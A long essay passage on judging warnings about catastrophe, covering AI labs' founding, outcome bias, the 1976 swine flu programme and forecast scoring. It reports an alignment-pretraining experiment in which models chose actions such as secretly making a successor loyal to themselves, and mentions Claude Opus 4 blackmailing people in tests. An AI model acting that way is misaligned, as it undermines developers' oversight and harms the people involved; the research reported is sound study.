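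Eliezer Yudkowsky helped connect DeepMind with Peter Thiel and inspired one of its founders, according to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025). But Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, might have reached Thiel without him. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. *DeepMind and Google* calls the lecture he gave there an "alibi". He then won Thiel over at a party by talking about chess. Business Insider reports that he had prepared for that conversation for a year too. Yudkowsky had begun as an enthusiast who wanted superhuman AI sooner, so some of his influence on Thiel may not have come from warnings.

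The role of worried investors is easy to exaggerate. In the forum discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, the writer corrected the post after Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, pointed out that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The evidence on OpenAI is much better, because a lawsuit between two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, made their private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first," and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI." The following month he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement," in an email that The Verge (2026) lists among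 the exhibits from this year's trial.

This is close to Szilard's reasoning in 1939 that if somebody is going to build a dangerous technology, it had better be us. Musk still feared Google after OpenAI started. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress," and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that in 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than Altman's emails to Musk in May and June 2015, in which he gave Google as the reason and didn't mention Yudkowsky. Altman made the remark eight years later, about a man who by then was among his best-known critics, and it suits an AI company to suggest that its critics helped create it. Both accounts could be true if Yudkowsky persuaded Altman that general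 AI was possible and dangerous, and Google made it seem urgent.

In an interview covered by The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership. He described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as principled and genuinely worried about AI. But Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, well before the split, and he is hardly neutral, having just lost a lawsuit against Altman that he filed too late. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* summarises a New York Times investigation that also concluded that, at all three companies, the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it.

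Musk now thinks that founding OpenAI sped up the race he had hoped to slow.

### Would similar systems have come anyway?

The opposing view is that cheap computing power, plentiful data and the prospect of profit would have produced similar AI at about the same time. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who led its research, made part of this case in a July 2017 email released by OpenAI (2024). He argued that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. Judging by history, he wrote, "the right algorithms will be found" once there is enough hardware.

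He also estimated how many graphics chips, which do most of the computing in AI training, each laboratory had. Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000, Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600. Facebook's laboratory is especially useful evidence because fear of AI can't explain the company's investment. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. The companies were already competing for staff. Early that year, when OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since its launch, Facebook was paying $800,000 a year to one researcher OpenAI wanted.

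Ernest Lawrence, one of the physicists behind the American bomb, held a similar view of nuclear fission. Wellerstein quotes him as writing that if the Germans had kept their discovery of fission secret, Americans would have found it within a few weeks.

Hardware may not settle the matter. Sutskever was asking for money to buy chips, and in the same email he predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would prove a long-standing theorem. Neither had happened by July 2020. Companies with the chips also had to want general AI. Altman told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream" the idea was in 2014. DeepMind already had the goal but needed the chips, and Hassabis chose Google over Musk's rival offer mainly because Google could provide them, according to *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's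 book.

Much of this disagreement goes away once both sides name a date. Suppose, for illustration, that the warnings made powerful AI arrive three years earlier.

| Powerful AI exists by | Chance without the warnings | Chance with them | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| 2028 | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| 2031 | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| 2040 | 95% | 97% | +2 points |

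The warnings hastened AI enough to matter in 2028, but by 2040 it would have reached nearly the same point without them. The emails show that worry about AI motivated the founding of OpenAI, so it is hard to believe that this worry had no effect on timing. Given what Google and Facebook already had, an effect of a few years seems more plausible than one of decades.

### Faster AI and safer AI

Hastening AI does not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely. People who worried about AI also created the field of AI safety research, paid for most of its early work and argued for regulation. In his first email, Altman promised that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation." In November 2015 he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. A grader would want to know what became of these promises.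 But Coefficient Giving would hardly have made $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025 if nobody had warned about AI.

The chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose that without any warnings these chances were 60% by 2040 and 10%, or 6% overall. If the warnings raised the first figure to 80%, they still reduced the overall risk as long as they cut the second below 7.5%. At 7% the overall risk is 5.6%, and at 8% it is 6.4%. So the warnings could have sped up AI considerably and still reduced the danger, but they would have increased it if they had improved safety slightly less.

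Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to say which happened. A grader can at least avoid treating "they helped to start OpenAI" as proof of harm or "they founded AI safety" as proof of benefit.

### Whether models learn from warnings about AI

Warnings might also influence AI systems directly. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about how AI might deceive its makers. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might pick up the idea that AI assistants behave like that, and act accordingly. The warnings would then be self-fulfilling, unlike the self-defeating forecasts discussed earlier.

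In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The first version was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The third got the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems misbehaving, about 1% of the total. The fourth got the same amount of invented text about AI systems behaving well.

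They then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. In one situation, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Some of the situations came from the same articles and podcasts about AI risk as the invented documents, and the rest came from textbooks that hadn't been used for those documents.

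| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The third row gives the most direct test of whether warnings do harm, and the effect is small. The extra stories of misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices by six points on questions that resembled the stories and not at all on the others. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to train each version several times, so they can't say how much of a six-point gap might be luck. The third version scored 50%, as would a model that picked at random, so it is hard to say that it preferred misaligned actions.

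The filtered model did 14 points better than the ordinary one. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including neutral news and old films, so we can't blame the difference on people who warn about AI.

The effect of the bad stories reversed after a second stage of training, in which developers train a model to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour then made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the harm lasted when they added the bad stories only near the end of the first stage. The benefit of the good stories also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of good behaviour.

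Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and they warn that these models are far behind the best systems, which also go through much longer second-stage training. Still, the results give people who warn about AI little reason to stop. Adding good examples worked far better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so someone had to think of that action first.

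### When a warner helps to cause the event

An ordinary accuracy score is misleading when a warning can influence the outcome. Suppose a warner says there is a 30% chance that companies will race to build dangerous AI by a certain date, a sceptic says 10%, and the race happens. The warner gets the better Brier score, 0.49 against the sceptic's 0.81 (lower is better). But she would get the same score whether or not her warning helped cause the race.

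| | Chance without her warning | Chance with it | Her Brier score | Chance the race needed her warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She saw a danger that already existed | 30% | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
| She helped to create the danger | 10% | 30% | 0.49 | 67% |

(The last column assumes that her warning could start a race but never prevent one. In the second row, a race happens in 30 of every 100 histories with the warning, and 10 of those would have had one anyway.)

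In the second history, the sceptic was right about what would have happened without the warning, and failed only to predict the warning's effect. The warner deserves credit for insight only if she foresaw that effect. She could have shown this by publishing two figures, "10% if nobody listens to me and 30% if worried people start a company." Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid-19 forecasters limited the problem in another way, by predicting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect.

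Dated documents can help separate an old warning's insight from its influence. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk an essay called *Should AI be open?*, which argued that giving away advanced AI could be dangerous. Within an hour of seeing it, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The essay probably had little influence on this point, though someone who read only those emails might conclude that it changed OpenAI's policy. Altman had written seven months earlier that the founders would keep discussing which work to release and which to hold back, and his plan for the board's consent also came before the essay.

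Rivals' plans help to show what would have happened otherwise. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small model about as capable as its GPT-3 of 2020 "before Stability or someone else does." (The email came out in the lawsuit and is on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.) So he expected somebody else to release such a model soon, roughly two years after OpenAI had built one. But rivals had learned from OpenAI's published work, so this gap is not an exact measure of how far OpenAI advanced the technology. The best comparison is with groups that neither feared AI nor copied those who did, but few such groups were left by 2022.

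A grader can also look for the parts of a warning that its author could not have affected. Einstein and Szilard wrote privately to an American president, so they can't have caused the German nuclear programme to stall, and a grader can assess their fear of it in the ordinary way. They also had no effect on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Only the date of the first bomb is hard to grade, because they may have helped to bring it forward.

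In the same way, people who warned about AI and helped to start AI companies should get little credit for predicting that companies would race, and less than usual for predicting when powerful AI would arrive. Their claim that such systems would be hard to control is easier to test fairly, though not perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail by Claude Opus 4 as evidence for their theory. If the model had learned from stories that AI systems blackmail people, its behaviour would be just as dangerous but would be weaker evidence that AI develops alien drives of its own. Testing this would require training a similar model without those stories and checking whether it still blackmails people.

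## Judging the decision instead of the outcome

Graders who can't tell whether a warning was accurate or what difference it made can still ask whether the people who acted on it decided well. Guenier raised the same question by comparing the Year 2000 repairs to fire insurance.

Suppose two health ministers see the same evidence and buy the same vaccine, but an epidemic strikes only one of their countries. Neither could have known which country it would strike, so their decisions were equally good, and grading them by what happened would reward luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, add that knowing an outcome can't improve a decision unless the decision-maker is clairvoyant.

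They allow two exceptions. If we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. And if people face the same choice many times, the outcomes help them estimate the odds, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows roughly how many are red. The second exception doesn't apply to a catastrophe that could happen only once.

### How outcomes colour judgment

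Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to see whether people judge decisions by their outcomes even when they shouldn't. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with heart pain. An operation would add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students had all the information available when the decision was made, but they rated the choice to operate lower when they read that the man had died.

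Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case online with 692 people, who each read only one version.

| Study | Who decided | Average rating, operation succeeded | Average rating, operation failed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 students | Doctor | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Original, 20 students | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
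| Replication, 692 people | Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Replication, 692 people | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size is the gap measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the original students rated both versions and some remembered their earlier answers, which probably narrowed the gap. The replication also covered only one scenario, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

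Believing that outcomes shouldn't count doesn't prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no showed the bias anyway. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes shouldn't count, and they still rated the decision to operate 0.75 points higher when the operation succeeded.

In another experiment, students rated decisions about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. When someone turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated the choice 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost. The result of a gamble affected the ratings even when the person had declined it. Taking the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. A government that pays for a precaution is in much the same position as the person who takes the certain $200. If the disaster never comes, everyone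 can see that skipping the precaution would have turned out fine, and the government looks foolish.

Outcome bias can even lead people to rank a worse decision above a better one. In the last experiment, students read about a classmate who drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then from an ordinary deck. Red cards won money for both the student and the classmate. Switching decks makes sense after a loss, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red cards, and much less sense after a win. But when the classmate won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. When the classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

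### Fifty good grants and nothing to see

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and a grant removes a tenth of that risk. The chance falls to 0.9%, so the grant has a 0.1% chance of changing the outcome. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the grant still saves 10,000 lives on average. At a cost of $10 million, that is $1,000 per life.

Suppose a funder makes 50 such grants, each against an independent 1% risk. The chance that they avert at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. So even if every grant works as the funder hoped, there is about a 95% chance that the grants avert no catastrophes.

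Because of the prevention paradox, a grader couldn't recognise the lucky 5% either. The chance that none of the 50 disasters happens is 64% with the grants and 61% without them. If none happens, someone who started out 50% confident that the grants worked should become only 51% confident. The funder would need to make about 57,000 such grants before we could expect the outcomes to show, at odds of 20 to one, whether the grants worked. Coefficient Giving has made a little over 6,000 grants of all kinds since its founding.

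### The swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a flu pandemic that never came. Hansen and Tickner counted this among their four false alarms. Neustadt and Fineberg reviewed the decision for the next administration's health secretary in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They found a good deal wrong with it, but they did not count the absence of a pandemic as an error.

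By March 1976, officials had limited but alarming evidence. A flu virus normally found in pigs had spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Thirteen had fallen ill, one had died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. Scientists believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies. But investigators had looked for the virus elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and had found no further spread between people. The virus had also been mild when people last caught it, in the 1920s.

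On 10 March the government's advisers on immunisation agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued for a number at the meeting. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, then wrote in a memo that a pandemic was a strong possibility and gave his superiors two weeks to decide. President Ford announced the programme that month. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. Officials suspended it on 16 December to investigate a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them.

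Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for combining the decision to order the vaccine with the decision to inject everyone. The order was urgent because manufacturers had to buy the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but the second decision could have waited. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would justify changing course, but nobody answered. Sencer could have proposed a trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Without one, Ford had no agreed reason to reconsider in July, even though the virus had not reappeared.

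In *Reflections*, the review's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg judge that a smaller response would have been good enough even if the virus had come back. That makes this a criticism of the decision and not of the outcome. Whether they are right depends on how much harm a delay would have done. Suppose that vaccinating everyone causes harm S through side effects, and that waiting for a second outbreak causes extra harm D if there is a pandemic, because people get the vaccine later. If the chance of a pandemic is p, waiting is the better choice when

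p × D < (1 − p) × S

At a 2% chance, waiting is better unless the delay would do more than 49 times as much harm as the side effects. At 20%, the threshold falls to four times. So the advisers' unspoken disagreement mattered a lot. Neustadt and Fineberg's evidence that a delay would have been harmless is rather weak, because it comes partly from sceptical state officials who claimed afterwards that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak.

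Officials couldn't have known how large S would be, since nobody had yet linked flu vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome. A grader shouldn't blame them for missing that danger. But Alexander had a general reason for caution, which was that doctors shouldn't put foreign material into 200 million bodies without a clear need.

Sencer's plan also relied on assumptions that nobody had listed, including that one dose per person would be enough and that no new law would be needed on who would pay for injuries. Trouble over children's doses slowed the programme, and a dispute over liability nearly stopped it before Congress passed a law. The advisers mostly thought about the worst case. One of them, Reuel Stallones, described their logic as four boxes, combining pandemic or no pandemic with programme or no programme, in which the only failure was a pandemic without a programme. This logic ignores the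 drawbacks of an unnecessary programme, although nearly everyone thought that a pandemic probably would not happen.

The review is also subject to hindsight. Califano, the health secretary, commissioned it after the programme had gone badly, and the advisers gave their private probabilities after they knew no pandemic had come. Like the students who misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips, they may have recalled figures that were too low. Some of the scientists had given written estimates for a colleague's academic paper, and those would be better evidence.

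### What the L'Aquila courts blamed scientists for

Italian courts also had to separate a bad outcome from bad judgment after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009. The trial judge convicted six scientists and an official for assessing the risk superficially and for reassuring residents, some of whom then stayed indoors. He explained that he had not convicted them for failing to predict the earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists but held the official responsible for the reassurance, because he had told a television interviewer that the small tremors were a good sign since they released energy. The supreme court upheld that ruling and his two-year sentence. All three courts tried to judge what the defendants did with the knowledge they had, though it is hard to believe that anyone would have been tried without the earthquake.

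### Hits-based giving

Some funders of work on catastrophic risk say they expect most of their bets to fail. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, explained this policy for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He would consider a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths as promising as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Open Philanthropy would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the average payoff was high enough. His examples of successful bets include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which led to the "Green Revolution" in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He admits that these may be a biased sample.

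Karnofsky's approach omits several ordinary safeguards. Open Philanthropy did not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Karnofsky thought that the best grants would often look overconfident and poorly informed to outsiders, and that some of them really would be.

Outcomes can still test this approach in most kinds of philanthropy. If each of 50 grants has a 10% chance of a large success, the chance of at least one is 99.5%, so having none would suggest that the funder had overestimated the odds. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposes a study to find out how often such grants succeed. But this test doesn't work for the grants in the earlier example, which each have a 0.1% chance of success. Nobody can measure their success as they could measure a harvest, because it would be a catastrophe that didn't happen.

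### When "a good bet" excuses anything

A funder who can always say that a failed grant was a good bet may never have to admit a mistake. That defence works only if the risk was as large as the funder believed. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that leading estimates of such risks are often far too high.

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad examines the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Thorstad finds no detailed argument for this figure, and says most experts doubt that today's biotechnology lets amateurs create radically new pathogens. A fair reason not to rule the danger out is that amateurs in 2085 will have much better tools, and nobody can have evidence about them yet. But this supports an estimate of 1 in 3,000 about as well as it supports 1 in 30.

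Such differences can turn a good bet into a bad one. If the risk in the earlier example had been 0.01% instead of 1%, the $10 million grant would have saved only 100 lives on average, at $100,000 each. If the funder could have saved lives elsewhere for $5,000 each, the grant would have been a bad choice, but the visible record would almost certainly be the same, with no disaster either way.

Defenders often answer that when the stakes are enormous, even a 1% chance is reason enough to act. Thorstad responds in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that people have to justify the 1% estimate itself. If a claim was implausible to begin with and has little evidence behind it, its probability may be much lower.

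Graders can also find errors in a funder's reasoning without waiting for an outcome. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people overvalue reducing one risk because they forget the others that would remain. If humanity faces the same chance of extinction every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century to our expected future, whether the risk is 1% or 20% per century. A higher risk makes the cut larger but leaves less of a future to save. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) disagrees in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The usual reply to such arguments is that the danger may fall sharply after this century, which would make surviving it worth far more. A funder should say which assumption a grant depends on.

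### Four possible safeguards

Written reasons and probabilities stop people from changing their story later. Open Philanthropy aimed to publish the main pros and cons of a grant, its key premises, the process, and how a reader could check them. But in 2016 its staff first made the case internally, and other staff turned it into a public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, so a grader should ask for the internal version. A written probability can still be wrong, so the funder should also state the lowest risk at which the grant would still be the best choice. In the example it is 0.2%, because at that level the grant saves 2,000 lives for $10 million, or one for every $5,000. Critics can then argue about whether the risk is above 0.2%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

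Outside review is the best protection against inflated estimates. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted competent scientists from outside the close circle of influenza specialists to check its logic. Open Philanthropy was less concerned about such circles, and Karnofsky wrote that he lived with people who shared his interest in effective giving and didn't want to lose his friends' advice. Staff had to tell decision-makers about their connections, but since August 2017 the organisation has not written publicly about personal relationships with its partners. Reviewers shouldn't have a veto, since cautious ones might well have rejected the pill, but each could give a probability before hearing the others. If the funder says 1% and five informed outsiders all say less than 0.05%, the funder may still be right, but it can't claim that any reasonable person would have made the same bet.

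Comparing a choice with the rejected options also helps. Mass vaccination looks sensible compared with doing nothing about a possible repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic, but less so compared with stockpiling the vaccine. For a grant, the natural comparison is with applications the same funder turned down. Some of those projects will have found money elsewhere, so a grader can see what both groups achieved.

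A grader can count intermediate results. Suppose the funder gives each of its 50 grants a 30% chance of reaching a stated milestone within three years, such as a cheap air filter that removes viruses in tests. About 15 should succeed. If the estimates were right and the projects independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would be 4%, and the chance of five or fewer would be below 1 in 1,000. So the funder could clearly fail this test. Passing it would show that the funder can pick capable teams, but neither this test nor the other safeguards can confirm that the risk of a pandemic was really 1%.

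### A rubric for decisions

A grader could turn these points into a short list of questions. The last column applies them to the swine flu programme.

| Question | What earns full marks | Swine flu programme |
|---|---|---|
| Did they record probabilities and assumptions beforehand? | A dated document with ranges | No. The advisers kept their numbers to themselves |
| Did they work out how low the risk could be before another choice became better? | A stated break-even figure | No |
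| Did people with no stake check the reasoning? | Separate estimates, made before any discussion | No. Sencer chaired the meeting and chose the committee |
| Did they compare serious alternatives, including waiting? | Costs and benefits for each | Partly. Sencer's memo listed a smaller response |
| Did they plan for the likeliest case as well as the worst? | A plan for what happens if no disaster comes | No |
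| Did they say what would change their minds? | A trigger that anyone could check | No |
| Did they watch for early results and respond to them? | Milestones with dates, and changes when they were missed | Partly. They caught the side effect, but months without the virus changed nothing |

An answer that nobody wrote down should earn no marks, because otherwise people could fill the gaps after learning the outcome. Where possible, the grader should give reviewers a file that ends on the day of the decision, so that the outcome can't influence them.

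The grader should choose decisions at random, including some that turned out well and some refusals to act. An official who had ignored the Fort Dix cases without much thought would have looked wise by December 1976 but scored no better than Sencer on most of these questions.

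## Standards for dated forecasts, bets and self-scoring

Most old warnings are hard to grade because they lack something, such as a date, a probability or a definition. Nobody can add these fairly once they know the outcome, so a warning has to include them from the start. Seismologists, who also forecast rare disasters, have spent 25 years working out how to write forecasts that meet this requirement.

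### Earthquake forecasts filed in advance

In 1985 the US Geological Survey gave a 95% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike near Parkfield, California, by 1993. It struck in 2004. One miss can't show that the method was bad, because a 95% forecast should fail one time in 20. To judge a method, seismologists needed many forecasts, and they needed to test rival methods on the same earthquakes.

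*Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes such a contest, set up by a working group formed in 2001. The group asked for competing models instead of a consensus. It divided California into bins by small area and magnitude range, and each team forecast the number of earthquakes in each bin from 2006 to 2011. Teams could use only data from before 2006, so they couldn't fit their models to the earthquakes they were forecasting.

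The project grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which runs similar tests around the world. In August 2009, less than four months after the L'Aquila earthquake, it began a test in Italy. Researchers submitted 18 forecasts covering five and ten years to a testing centre in Zurich, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010).

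The usual score is a version of the log score. If a model expects λ earthquakes in a bin and n occur, the bin adds

n ln(λ) − λ

to the model's total, leaving out a term that is the same for every model. Suppose an earthquake strikes in a bin where one model expected 0.02 earthquakes and another expected 0.005. The first model gains ln(4), or about 1.4, on the second. The "− λ" applies to every bin, including the thousands where nothing happens, so exaggeration is costly. A model that expected 30 earthquakes across the state and saw 31 would have done worse by doubling all its numbers. It would have gained 31 × ln(2), or 21.5, from the earthquakes that happened and lost 30 for the extra ones it expected.

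By the end of the California test, 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more had occurred. In *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (2013), Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues compared the entries. A fairly simple forecast by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson won. They had mapped where small earthquakes had occurred since 1981 and assumed that larger ones would occur in the same places. Statisticians still argue about the best way to compare models, and *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) proposes additional tests for five Italian models.

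Nearly all of this procedure would work for catastrophic risks. Researchers could file forecasts with a third party, agree on the bins and the data, enter rival models, and count the empty bins. Filing forecasts early provides a stronger test than evaluating them in hindsight. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) warns about "pseudo-prospective" tests, in which modellers withhold recent data from the model but may know the data themselves. Anyone who grades a warning from 1985 may likewise already know what happened afterwards.

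Catastrophe researchers have far fewer events to test their forecasts against than seismologists do. California had 31 earthquakes in five years, while the world has had no nuclear war in 81. Seismologists can also learn about large earthquakes from small ones, because both come from the same faults and each step up in magnitude makes them about ten times rarer. No such rule connects a hacked computer network to human extinction. A forecaster who uses small events to test a claim about large ones has to argue that they share a cause, and critics can dispute that argument even if every forecast about the small events is correct.

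### Funders who score themselves

Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, attach forecasts to many of their grants, such as a 70% chance that a group will have staff in two more European countries by a given date. Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due and 743 had been scored as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. About half the events happened, and someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.250.

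A Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty is the score for always giving the average rate. Open Philanthropy's figures were 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250. Its staff were therefore well calibrated but not very good at telling which grants would reach their goals. According to Prieto, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser suggests that this takes research, whereas staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

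Their worst results came from forecasts above 90%, where slightly more than half the events happened. There were only eight such forecasts, so about three must have failed. Even if each event had been 92% likely, the chance of three or more failures would have been only about 2%.

The missing scores are a bigger concern. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, mostly because staff score a grant's forecasts only when they consider renewing it. If those had averaged a score of 0.30, the whole advantage over always saying 50% would have disappeared. Staff also usually scored their own forecasts and sometimes controlled the outcome, as when they forecast an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant.

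Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still make such forecasts, though it closed its separate fund for forecasting research in March 2026. It doesn't appear to have published a newer accuracy score.

GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health, found a similar pattern in 198 of its own forecasts. Events it considered likely happened a little less often than it expected, and unlikely ones a little more often, according to its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Some of its other forecasts couldn't resolve on time because they concerned its own future work. For example, it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it hadn't updated the estimate.

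These records show that a funder can score hundreds of forecasts with little effort. They reveal little about the funder's views on catastrophe, because the forecasts were about hiring, campaigns and research milestones.

### Scoring a scenario about AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, compared its first months with what happened. They divided each quantity's actual rate of change by the predicted rate, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

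Accuracy varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. The length of coding task that AI could handle was growing slightly faster than predicted when compared with the authors' model, but at two-thirds of the predicted speed when compared with their published graph, which contained an error.

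The average depends on how we group the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that those seven wouldn't dominate, and got 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Their reason is sensible, and their choice lowered their score. But they should have chosen the method in April 2025, when nobody could know which one would give them a higher score.

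A grade for pace also builds in the timing defence, because it assumes that the scenario is right about everything except speed. Someone who predicts a flood and sees the river rise a third of the way to flood level could report "33% of the predicted pace", even if the river never floods. The grade also leaves out the most alarming part of the scenario, since benchmarks and revenue can't show whether a superintelligent AI would turn against people.

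New data later raised the grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July 2026 that put the pace at about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% in August. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution to research was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They admitted that three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

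They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Graders should keep both the August and November forecasts. If such AI arrives in 2027, the authors deserve credit for the scenario and the latest update, but less for the forecasts in between.

### A panel of experts and a survey of misses

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public new questions about AI for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to continue through 2028. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

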